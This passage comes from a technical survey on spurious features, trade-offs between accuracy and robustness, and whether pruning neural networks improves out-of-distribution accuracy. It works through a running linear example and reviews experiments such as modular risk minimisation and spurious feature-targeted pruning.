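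In their smallest example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit this example are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, the smaller weights of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s also fit it. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, this second model equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

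Neither model was trained on data in which z₂ varies. The model without s assigns z₂ an effect of 0, while the model with s assigns it an effect of α. The true effect is 2, so the model with s is closer for any α between 0 and 4, and removing s increases the error on new examples in which z₂ varies. For α = −1, removing s reduces the error.

The result applies when there are fewer training examples than core features, so the training data do not vary in some directions. The spurious feature s must relate to the target in those unseen directions much as it does in the seen ones, and it must follow the same formula at test time as in training. If s can change independently of the core features, Khani and Liang prove that the model using it has a larger worst-case error than the model without it.

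In the running example, deleting all the spurious coordinates doesn't reduce accuracy, because the core coordinate already varies in the training set and determines the label. The core features of a picture are harder to learn from a few examples, and deleting spurious features does reduce accuracy there. Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 photographs from CelebA to predict whether a person wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

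| Group | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Neither | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy rose by up to 26 points in the groups where the two attributes disagreed. That trade-off is worthwhile if the correlation is expected to break. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the overall gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy coming from directions not seen in training.

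Khani and Liang also recovered much of the lost accuracy without collecting more labels. They used the full model, which includes the earrings feature, to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that feature on the original and newly labelled photographs. The new model scored 83.2% overall and 58.7% on people with earrings only. Training on the full model's labels had built its estimates for unseen directions into the new model's weights on the core features.

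Removing only some spurious features can increase reliance on the others, as with the reweighted backgrounds in the city-car pictures. In one of Khani and Liang's linear examples, removing one of two correlated spurious features raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. This is a particular problem when there are thousands of spurious dimensions and nobody can list them all.

### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

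If the core features leave some labels uncertain and the spurious features resolve that uncertainty, a classifier that ignores the spurious features must lose standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this limit for every classifier, so no training method can avoid it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a similar loss of accuracy remains for models that learn from examples in their input, even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

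Adversarial robustness and robustness to shift can also conflict unavoidably, even with a perfect core feature. In the running example, an L2 budget of 2 lets the adversary change a cow's core coordinate to a camel's while the spurious coordinates still lean towards "cow". If the spurious correlations reverse at test time, an unaltered camel looks exactly like this altered cow. No classifier can label both correctly, so its robust accuracy and its accuracy after the reversal add up to at most 100%.

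Robustness at such a budget may not be desirable. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes perturbations that change an example's true class from those that don't. Reversing the only core coordinate arguably turns the cow into a camel, in which case "camel" is the right answer. This conflict disappears at budgets too small to make the core coordinate unreliable.

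On standard image datasets, it seems possible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust to small attacks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between pictures of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, while attacks are usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031. They prove that if all possible pictures of different classes are at least twice this limit apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible picture is perfectly accurate and robust to these attacks.

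Training may not find that classifier, because a training set contains only a few of the possible pictures. Yang and colleagues improved robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network then scored 84.69% on unaltered pictures, still about nine points below an ordinary network. Separation between classes also does not protect against shift, because the distance between pictures of cows and camels may come largely from the grass and sand in the background.

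In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary from the most accurate one, for classifiers that can have any boundary. As the budget ε shrinks, this distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because in the smooth case the constant can grow in proportion to the dimension d, whereas the budget that reverses their weak features shrinks only as 1/√d.

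Training can miss a robust solution even when a network could represent one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study data whose classes each consist of several separate clusters, k in total. A two-layer ReLU network could use one unit per cluster and withstand L2 attacks of size proportional to √d, where d is the input dimension. But gradient descent makes each unit respond to an average of clusters, so attacks smaller by a factor of about √k succeed. Training the network to predict the cluster rather than just the class restores the robustness.

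Some reliance on backgrounds is similarly avoidable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the final layer of an ImageNet network reduced its reliance on backgrounds with a minimal drop in accuracy on the original pictures. The network had evidently learned usable core features, but ordinary training had given them too little weight. In the running example, the core-only classifier meets all three goals at any L∞ or L2 budget below 1, so any worse result at those budgets comes from the training method.

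## What the theory predicts for pruning

In the running example, gradient descent gives the core coordinate the largest single weight. The classifier fails because 10,000 much smaller spurious weights have a larger combined effect. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and engineers mostly use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, so it might repair the classifier by removing the spurious weights and keeping the core one.

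### Removing the smallest weights

If the core coordinate has a weight of 1, the spurious block has a total length of at least m = 5.55, the guaranteed margin of the equal vote. If that length is exactly 5.55 and all D = 10,000 spurious weights are equal, each is m/√D, or about 0.056. The core weight is 18 times as large, so pruning the smallest weights first removes every spurious coordinate before the core one.

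Suppose k spurious coordinates remain. At p = 1/2 they add noise with a standard deviation of m√(k/D), while the core still contributes 1, so the error rate is

Φ(−(1/m)√(D/k)).

The error is about 43% with all 10,000 spurious coordinates and about 4% with 100. With 18 or fewer, it is zero at any p, because the remaining spurious coordinates can't outweigh the core even when all of them are wrong.

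Random pruning does much worse. Keeping 101 of the 10,001 coordinates at random deletes the core 99% of the time. A vote of the 101 remaining weak cues is then right on 84% of in-distribution examples and 50% of examples at p = 1/2. Even mild random pruning does slight harm on average. If a random half of the coordinates remains, the error at p = 1/2 is 40% when the core survives and 50% when it doesn't, for an average of 45%. So the theory doesn't predict that smaller models are more robust in general, because the effect of pruning depends on which weights are removed.

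The figure of 4% is too optimistic because real training doesn't produce equal spurious weights. In a training set of 1,000 examples, some coordinates agree with the label more often than others by chance. Gradient descent gives those coordinates larger weights, so pruning by size keeps them. After one step from zero, with the core weight again set to 1, the spurious weights average 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The 100 largest average about 0.18, and their coordinates agree with the label on about 59% of training examples but only 55% of new ones.

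| Spurious coordinates kept | Error at p = 0.50, equal weights of 0.056 | Error at p = 0.50, weights after one step | Error at p = 0.45, weights after one step | In-distribution error, weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43% | 46% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 42% | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 4% | 29% | 68% | 6% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

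Pruning by size still helps, but it has to remove many more weights. A larger training set would make the spurious weights more equal. With a million examples, every spurious weight after one step would be close to 0.1, and keeping 100 of them would give an error of about 16% at p = 1/2.

The last column of the table shows a practical problem. Going from 1,000 spurious coordinates to 100 makes the classifier more accurate out of distribution but less accurate in distribution. In-distribution accuracy falls because the core feature and the remaining cues no longer favour the correct label by an overwhelming majority on every example. Someone who pruned until in-distribution validation accuracy began to fall would therefore stop too early.

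Retraining after pruning can remove most of the remaining error. By a standard approximation, the 100 surviving spurious coordinates can reach a margin of only about 0.1 on their own, compared with 1 for the core. The max-margin classifier over the remaining 101 coordinates therefore relies almost entirely on the core. But gradient descent approaches that classifier only logarithmically, and its first step from zero reproduces the earlier weights, so brief retraining would change little.

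### When pruning removes the wrong weights

These predictions depend on the core coordinate having a large weight. If the core coordinate equals s times y, its weight relative to the spurious block shrinks in proportion to s. Below s = m/√D, about 0.056, the core has the smallest weight, so pruning removes it first. Even when pruning leaves the core in place, a small core coordinate contributes little to the output. At s = 0.2, pruning removes the spurious weights, which are all equal, before the core weight, but with 100 spurious weights left the error at p = 1/2 is still 47%.

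Some pruning methods raise this threshold. Wanda, a popular method for pruning language models, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of the input it acts on, as described in *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This is a sensible way to preserve a layer's output on ordinary data, but in the running example it counts a small core feature's scale twice. The core's score is proportional to s² and each spurious score to 0.056, so Wanda would remove the core first whenever s is below about 0.24. For s between 0.056 and 0.24, cruder pruning by weight size alone would be safer.

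Pruning the smallest weights also can't remove a single strong spurious feature. In an example from Puli and colleagues, one spurious coordinate is ten times as large as the core feature, which predicts the label perfectly. After one step of gradient descent, the spurious weight is 8 times the core weight, and the noise weights are tiny. Pruning removes the noise weights first and would remove the core weight next. Once the noise weights are gone, the classifier follows the spurious coordinate on every example, so its accuracy at test time is 10%, the same as that coordinate's.

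Retraining would eventually help here, for a different reason than in the running example. Without the noise coordinates, the classifier can fit the exceptions to the spurious rule only through the core coordinate, and the max-margin classifier over the two remaining coordinates ignores the spurious one. So pruning can help by removing weak cues or by removing the spare capacity for memorising exceptions. An experiment that reports only the final accuracy wouldn't distinguish these two effects.

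The effect of pruning also depends on the training method. In the running example, Adam tends to give the core and nearly all of the spurious coordinates weights of the same size, so pruning by size is little better than pruning at random. *Watch Your Step* proves that in deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant step size, Adam doesn't maximise any fixed margin of the usual kind. The final direction of the weights depends on their starting values, so the theory gives no general rule for which weights will end up smallest in these networks.

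### Rotating the coordinates

So far, the core feature has had its own coordinate. Rotating the data replaces the 10,001 coordinates with the same number of perpendicular mixtures of them, without changing the information or the distances between examples. Gradient descent from zero weights learns the same classifier in the new coordinates, with the same margin and the same 43% error at p = 1/2.

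Pruning gives a very different result after a random rotation. The rotation spreads the core's weight of 1 over all 10,001 new weights, so no single weight holds the core any more. The core contributes only about 0.01 to each, while a typical weight is 0.056. Keeping the 101 largest weights leaves an error of about 48% at p = 1/2, compared with 4% before the rotation. The pruned classifier is still right on about 99.8% of in-distribution examples, so an ordinary test would show hardly any damage.

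This is an instance of a more general limit on rotationally invariant learning algorithms, whose predictions don't change when the training and test inputs are rotated together. Examples include logistic regression with an L2 penalty, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from suitably random starting weights. Such an algorithm can't prefer features that occupy a single coordinate, because it treats every direction alike. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proves that for any such algorithm there is a problem with one relevant feature on which it needs a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of features. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

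Ng's simulations used 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, one of them relevant. As the number of features grew, the error with the L1 penalty stayed low, while the error with the L2 penalty rose rapidly towards 50%.

Collecting more examples than features does not close this gap when the labels are random draws from the true probabilities, as Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*. With d features, s of them relevant (s is a count here), and n examples, the excess loss of any rotation-invariant algorithm is at least of order (d − 1)/n, while simple alternatives achieve s log d/n. For d = 10,001, n = 100,000 and one relevant feature, these are 0.1 and 0.00009, ignoring constants. The gap disappears if the learner is trained on the true probabilities instead of sampled labels.

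In both papers the extra features are irrelevant, and the tests are in-distribution. Spurious features are a harder case because they predict the label in training. But the remedy that Ghosh and colleagues analyse should work in the running example too. They write each weight as a product of two numbers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and run gradient descent on u and v. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and its feature's agreement with the label, so growth is exponential at first. Suppose every weight starts at 0.0001, and each spurious feature has a tenth of the core feature's agreement with the label. By the time the core weight has grown 10,000-fold to 1, each spurious weight has grown by a factor of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5. All 10,000 spurious weights together then add noise of only about 0.025. At this point, the classifier is practically always right without pruning,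 both at p = 1/2 and after a reversal. Like pruning, this method would lose its advantage in rotated coordinates.

A real network's architecture determines how arbitrary its internal coordinates are. Certain rotations of a transformer's weight matrices leave its output unchanged. Gu and colleagues choose rotations of this kind that concentrate importance in fewer weights, then prune. When they removed two of every four weights from the language model LLaMA3-70B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 3.4 points with the rotation and 8.1 without. The same function can therefore look easy or hard to prune, depending on the coordinates used for its weights. These experiments used ordinary text and didn't test whether rotation affects robustness to distribution shift.

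In other places a network has preferred coordinates. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) points out that one can't freely rotate a hidden layer unless its activation function is unaffected by rotation. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs changes what the network computes. This gives some reason to expect individual units to be meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that a core feature will have its own unit.

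### A guarantee for hypotheses that use few features

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) assume that distinguished features exist and ask what a learner gains by using few of them. They are motivated by a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, so the puzzle is what justifies predicting that later ones will be green. Aaronson, Lee and Li answer that "green" depends on one feature, colour, while "grue" depends on two, colour and date.

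Let d be the number of features. (Aaronson and colleagues write n, which here already means the number of training examples.) A hypothesis is k-sparse if it uses at most k of the d features. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse and that a learner finds some k-sparse hypothesis h that fits every training example. Their theorem says that if

n ≥ C · (V + k log d)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has an error of at most ε on the test distribution, provided that the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution in training and at test time. All the other features can change in any way. C is a constant. V is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on k features, which is the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way.

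The proof has two steps. First, a classical result says that with enough examples, any hypothesis that fits the training set and comes from a class of limited size disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of the training distribution. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, and the k log d term arises because there are at most dᵏ ways to choose the k features. Second, whether h and f disagree on an example depends only on the features that h or f uses, so if the joint distribution of those features stays the same, the rate of disagreement does too.

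In the running example, a learner that considers only single coordinates (k = 1) can identify the core from 30 examples, while gradient descent can't do it with 1,000. A given spurious coordinate matches the label on all 30 examples with probability 0.55³⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Even with 10,000 spurious coordinates, the chance that at least one matches on all 30 is about 0.02%.

The theorem gives a much weaker bound for the pruned classifier with 101 coordinates. Here k log d is about 930, close to the number of training examples, so the bound is too loose to be useful. With a tenth as many coordinates, k log d would be about 92.

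### Why the features used by the hypothesis have to match

A hypothesis that fits the training data can fail on the test data even if the features in the true rule keep their distribution. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which f(x) = x₁ and a second feature, x₂, is 0 throughout training. As in the grue puzzle, with x₂ in place of the date, the hypothesis "x₁ if x₂ is 0, and the opposite of x₁ if x₂ is 1" fits the training set perfectly. If x₂ is 1 throughout the test, this hypothesis is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed.

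If h uses a spurious coordinate whose edge changes at test time, the joint distribution of that coordinate and the core changes, so the theorem's condition fails and its guarantee no longer applies. Sparsity reduces the number of features that have to stay the same to at most 2k, but it doesn't by itself keep a hypothesis from using spurious features.

A more general version of the theorem allows the distribution of the relevant features to change somewhat between training and test. Let r be the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability, over all events on the relevant features that have a test probability of at least ε. The required number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r. Suppose the edges in the running example reverse from p = 0.55 to p = 0.45. If h uses the core and one spurious coordinate, r is at least 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, which makes little difference. Each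 further spurious coordinate can multiply this lower bound by 0.82, so it is 0.13 with ten and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 100. The guarantee therefore remains useful with a few spurious coordinates but not with a hundred, which roughly matches the pruning table.

Aaronson and colleagues also cover the case where no k-sparse hypothesis is perfect. The bound on the test error is then (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any k-sparse hypothesis and λ is the lowest sum of training and test errors for any single k-sparse hypothesis. If every k-sparse hypothesis has a high training or test error, λ is large and the bound is weak.

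### From features to subspaces

The theorem depends on how many coordinates a rule uses, so rotating the data destroys its advantage, as it does for pruning. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend it to rules of the form g(Wx), where W reduces the input to k numbers, each a weighted sum of all the features. Such a rule depends on a k-dimensional subspace, and rotating the data rotates that subspace without changing its dimension. The condition is the same as before, except that the joint distribution is now taken over the subspace that h and f together use.

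With this generality, the bound on the VC dimension for rules built from polynomials is proportional to kd instead of k log d, so the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of features. This linear growth can't be avoided even for k = 1, because linear classifiers through the origin already have a VC dimension of d. The running example would need at least on the order of 10,000 examples, ten times as many as it has. The function g also needs some restriction, because if g is a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1, the rule can fit any labels on arbitrarily many points by varying only the direction of W.

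The extension also removes the reason for preferring the core. The equal vote uses 10,000 coordinates, but it depends on a single direction in the input, as the core-only classifier does, so the two are equally simple by the subspace count. With enough training data, the theorem would still guarantee that the vote agrees with the core on nearly all examples, but only for test distributions in which the vote keeps its relation to the label, which it does not when the edges reverse.

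The theorems also leave open how to find a good hypothesis. An exhaustive search for five coordinates among 10,001 would have to check about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets. Finding a subspace may be even harder. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems with several training environments and a one-dimensional core subspace. An exhaustive search can find this subspace from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can, under an assumption about the hardness of a related problem. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms and the role of large margins among their open problems.

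### Sparse weights and sparse features

Aaronson and colleagues count features, whereas pruning reduces the number of weights. The number of features and the number of weights are the same in a linear classifier, because each feature has one weight, but they can be very different in a network.

A network with the 10,001 inputs of the running example and 1,000 hidden units has about 10 million weights in its first layer. Removing 99% of them at random leaves about 100,000, or ten for each input, and on average fewer than one input loses all its connections. The layer is 99% sparse but still uses practically every spurious coordinate. In contrast, a network that connects the core coordinate to all 1,000 hidden units and no other input to any, with every later weight intact, is dense after its first layer but uses only one feature. The theorem covers this second network with k = 1, but gives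 no useful guarantee for the first.

In photographs, shape and background can occupy the same pixels, so counting inputs isn't enough there either. The relevant features would then be patterns inside the network, and how pruning affects those is an empirical question. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studied it in three families of language models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off a pattern that had survived pruning changed the model's output about as much as switching off one that pruning had damaged. The difference was at most 1.2%, and usually under 0.5%. This counts against the idea that pruning weights neatly selects the features that matter most to the output, though it doesn't show whether the surviving features were core or spurious.

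### Predicting incomes in Texas from data on California

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate their theory with an experiment on 2024 US census data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training data came from California and the out-of-distribution test data from Texas. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. The inputs were 29 features, such as age, education and place of birth. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column produced 711 columns, 287 of which came from the features usually used for this task.

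They trained logistic regression with 17 strengths of an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They repeated this with five random splits, each holding out a fifth of the Californians for validation. The table shows seven of the 17 strengths. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Columns with non-zero weights | Penalty strength (weakest = 1) | Balanced accuracy, California validation | Balanced accuracy, Texas |
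|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500,000 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 19,000 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 6,700 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 1,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 200 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701 | 20 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 702 | 1 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 columns and then falls by 9.5 points, while accuracy on the held-out Californians hardly changes, so an in-distribution test would have given almost no warning of the drop. Up to 102 columns, the gap between the two states stays below one point. The sparsest models are less accurate in both states and aren't unusually robust.

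The number of columns explains only part of the fall. In Texas, accuracy falls by 1.4 points as the count rises from 102 columns to 604, and by 8.1 points over the next 98 columns. Between the last two rows it falls by 1.7 points, although the count rises by only about one. The penalty changes most in these last rows, becoming 1,000 times weaker and allowing the existing weights to grow. The size of the weights therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number. The theorem doesn't capture this, because under it a feature counts as used however small its weight.

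Data preparation may have contributed. Aaronson and colleagues divided each column by its standard deviation in California. A category that applies to one Californian in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a "yes" becomes about 100 after scaling. A moderate weight on such a column hardly affects accuracy in California but could greatly reduce it in Texas if the category is more common there. They also encoded the two states separately, dropping the categories found only in Texas and filling those found only in California with zeros.

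The paper measures how much each column's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, just where accuracy in Texas began to fall. But the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all the features that the hypothesis and the true rule use, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The paper therefore describes the result as an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas, not as a check of the theorem's condition.

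The experiment also differs from pruning because the L1 penalty acts during training. In the running example, the penalty would make pruning unnecessary, because logistic regression with an L1 penalty would use only the core coordinate, as would the classifier with the largest L1 margin. Income has no such perfect predictor, so columns enter the model gradually as the penalty weakens.

The results are fairly encouraging for choosing a model by validation accuracy. Validation accuracy was highest at about 449 columns, where accuracy in Texas was 86.2%, 0.6 points below the peak there. Choosing the sparsest model within about one standard deviation of the best validation accuracy gave the model with 102 columns, which was also the best in Texas. One pair of states is too little evidence to recommend that rule in general.

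### Predictions that experiments can test

The calculations lead to several predictions, most of which need only a change to the data or the pruning method.

- At the same number of remaining weights, pruning by size should give better out-of-distribution accuracy than random pruning when the spurious evidence is spread over many weak coordinates. The advantage should mostly disappear if the spurious feature is one strong coordinate, unless long retraining follows.
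- Shrinking the core feature should reduce the benefit and eventually reverse it, and with Wanda's score this should happen at a larger scale of the core than with pruning by weight size.
- Rotating the inputs by a fixed random rotation before training should leave a fully connected network about as accurate as before if it was trained by gradient descent, but pruning its first layer should no longer help.
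- Pruning by size should help less after training with Adam than after gradient descent, at least in linear models.
- With few training examples, choosing which weights to keep on fresh data from the same distribution should work better than choosing them by size, because it avoids favouring coordinates that agreed with the label by chance.
- Among equally sparse networks, those that read fewer spurious inputs should do better under shift. If only the number of weights mattered, there would be no such difference.

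## What pruned networks do under distribution shift

The linear theory predicts that pruning helps when it removes spurious weights and keeps core ones, and that removing weights at random helps little or not at all. In the paper that contains Proposition 1, Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test of this on neural networks with a known spurious feature. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) had already found that small subnetworks chosen on one kind of text can transfer to another, but it studied changes in the text as a whole rather than a particular spurious cue.

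### A subnetwork that reads digits

Zhang and colleagues gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour, such as green for 2 and yellow for 4. In the first training environment, every picture has its digit's colour. In the second, 90% do and the rest have random colours. At test time, all the colours are random. The digit's shape always determines the label, so shape is a perfect core feature. If the two training environments are equally large, colour alone identifies the digit in 95.5% of training pictures and 10% of test pictures. An ordinary network had a test accuracy of about 58%, so it used both colour and shape.

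To look for a better subnetwork inside this one, they froze the trained weights and learned a mask. Each weight gets a number π, and the mask keeps that weight with probability 1/(1 + exp(−π)). At every step the algorithm draws a mask from these probabilities, measures the loss of the masked network and adjusts the π values by gradient descent. Because a yes-or-no draw has no gradient, the algorithm uses a smooth approximation of it. A penalty pushes the π values down, so a weight tends to be kept only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

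They first learned the mask on half of the randomly coloured pictures, where only shape reduces the loss. The resulting subnetwork classified digits well on the other half, although the full network relied heavily on colour. A second mask, trained to predict the colour instead of the digit, spread over more of the first layer. This suggests that colour occupied more of the network than shape did.

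The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because using unbiased labels to choose which of thousands of weights to keep is itself a form of training. The experiment proves that some subset of the frozen weights can recognise digits, but the full network may never have used that subset as a unit.

In a stricter experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested what they call the oracle subnetwork. They took a mask learned on randomly coloured pictures, reset the surviving weights to their values before training, and trained only those weights on the biased pictures. This builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone. The oracle subnetwork had about the same in-distribution accuracy as the full network but far higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

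Random subnetworks with the same share of weights stayed under 60%, about the same as the full network. Matching the oracle's sparsity in each layer made little difference, and the oracle did better at every sparsity tested. So sparsity alone did not help on this dataset. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose small models did better on minorities only with reweighting, although Zhang and colleagues present the two findings as contrary.

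When Zhang and colleagues kept the right mask but gave the surviving weights new random starting values, the gain disappeared. If the pattern of connections alone had favoured shape over colour, new starting values should have worked nearly as well. A plausible explanation is that the mask picks out weights that happened to start near values useful for detecting shapes.

### Modular risk minimisation

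The oracle has an unfair advantage, since its mask comes from data like the test data. Modular risk minimisation (MRM) is the practical version and uses only the training set. It has three stages:

1. Train the full network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask on the same training data, with a penalty for keeping weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their original starting values, fix all the others at zero, and train again.

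Zhang and colleagues tested MRM on the digits and on two harder datasets. One shows ten kinds of object on plain coloured backgrounds, and the other shows such objects in front of real scenes. The last column compares MRM's gain with the gain from training on data without the spurious relation.

| Dataset | Training pictures that follow the spurious rule | Ordinary training | MRM | Unbiased training data | Share of the gap closed |
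|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100% and 90% | 57.8% | 73.0% | 99.0% | 37% |
| Coloured objects | 80% and 60% | 43.7% | 54.9% | 72.4% | 39% |
| Objects in scenes | 90% and 70% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 56.5% | 11% |

MRM can also be combined with methods that use the environments. On the digits, it raised IRM's accuracy from 59.3% to 70.9%. It raised the accuracy of group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment, from 78.3% to 85.5%.

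It's odd that this works, because the second stage learns its mask on data where colour is useful. The running example offers a partial explanation. After one step of gradient descent, the core weight is 1 and a typical spurious weight is 0.1. The core coordinate adds 1 to the product of label and output on every example, while a typical spurious coordinate adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on average. If the penalty for keeping a weight is the same for every weight, the mask will drop the spurious weights long before the core weight. But if the core feature were scaled down to 0.1, it would also add only 0.01, and the mask would no longer favour it.

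That explanation doesn't cover the coloured digits, where colour alone gives the right answer on 95.5% of training pictures and would be well worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues point out that the labels contain no noise, so a mask can drop colour without losing any training accuracy, though training doesn't require this. They also reassigned the colours to different digits after learning the mask, and accuracy fell only slightly, so the mask had not just cut the connections for particular pairs such as green and 2.

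The choice of cue is the main limit on what these experiments show about spurious dimension. Colour takes ten values here and varies along at most three directions (red, green and blue), so the digits and the coloured objects don't test the argument about many weak cues. The real scenes come closest to testing it, and MRM gained least on them. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the scene task is hard even without a spurious relation, and because learning a mask differs from removing the smallest weights. But the best results for pruning come from low-dimensional spurious features, which is not where the linear theory predicts them.

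MRM also learns its mask without using information about which environment each example came from, unless it is combined with a method like IRM. In *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian describe a method that directly uses this information by keeping only features reused across several training environments.

### Pruning guided by low loss

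Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) object in *SFP* that MRM's mask does not specifically target spurious features. They also object that it needs out-of-distribution data, but that is true only of the oracle. They propose spurious feature-targeted pruning (SFP), which tries to identify during training the examples that the network gets right for the wrong reason.

SFP assumes that examples with the spurious feature have lower loss. If most cows stand on grass, the network soon learns to associate grass with cows, and its loss on cows on grass falls. SFP flags every training example whose loss is below a threshold. It penalises the strength of the network's last feature maps on those examples, then removes the directions in the maps that end up weakest. The penalty must be small enough, relative to the remaining error, that the network can still learn core features from the same pictures.

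Let u be the share of training examples without the spurious feature, and let σ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the features of the two groups overlap. Wang and colleagues use a linear approximation with squared error, in which the average loss of the two groups differs by about

(1 − 2u)(1 − σ).

They set the threshold at the previous step's average loss minus u(1 − 2u)(1 − σ), which for u = 0.1 is at most 0.08 below the average. Applying the formula exactly requires knowing u. The printed version also takes the absolute value of the difference, so late in training, once the average loss falls below half the subtracted amount, the threshold is above the average and would flag nearly everything.

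They tested SFP on the same kinds of dataset, but with weaker colour relations for the digits (80% and 60%).

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MRM | SFP | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.2% | 81.0% | 84.3% | 94.0% |
| Coloured objects | 59.2% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 75.8% |
| Objects in scenes | 27.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 45.5% |

SFP outperformed MRM on all three, but the gain over ordinary training was large only on the digits. The other gains were 1.8 points and 1 point, and the paper reports no spread between runs for them.

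In the table, MRM's gain on the coloured objects is only 1.5 points, down from 11.1 in the original experiment, even though the spurious relations were as strong. One obvious difference is that ordinary training reached only 87.6% accuracy on the training set in the original experiment and MRM reached 94.0%, whereas here both reached 99.99%. So part of the original gain on objects may have come from comparing MRM with a network that hadn't finished learning. Other details of the set-up may also have differed, and this explanation can't apply to the digits, where MRM did well both times.

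The low-loss assumption fails if the two groups are equally common or their features overlap completely, because the formula then gives a loss gap of zero and the threshold can't separate the groups. It also fails in the earlier example of geometric skew, where the rare cows on sand had unusually clear shapes. The max-margin classifier puts these cows exactly as far from its boundary as the common cows on grass, so both kinds have the same loss even though the classifier relies on the background.

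The running example breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because no training example is free of the spurious cues. On each example, about 5,500 of the 10,000 cues agree with the label, give or take 50. An example with low loss is one where a few dozen more cues than usual happen to agree. SFP would therefore penalise the features of a nearly arbitrary set of examples, in which the core feature is as strong as in any others. The criterion suits data with one conspicuous cue that has exceptions, such as a background colour. Wang and colleagues confirmed that, on data of that kind, examples with the spurious feature had lower loss throughout training, but they didn't test the method where the assumption is false.

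Some methods delete training examples instead of weights, which is also called pruning. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) prune data this way to counter spurious correlations, and Sagawa and colleagues also pruned data when they discarded majority examples. Deleting examples changes which correlations are in the training data, while masking weights limits how the network can use them, so success with one is not evidence that the other works. Token pruning, a third kind, discards parts of each input to save computation. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) examines how this affects worst-group accuracy.

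### Learning rates that give both properties

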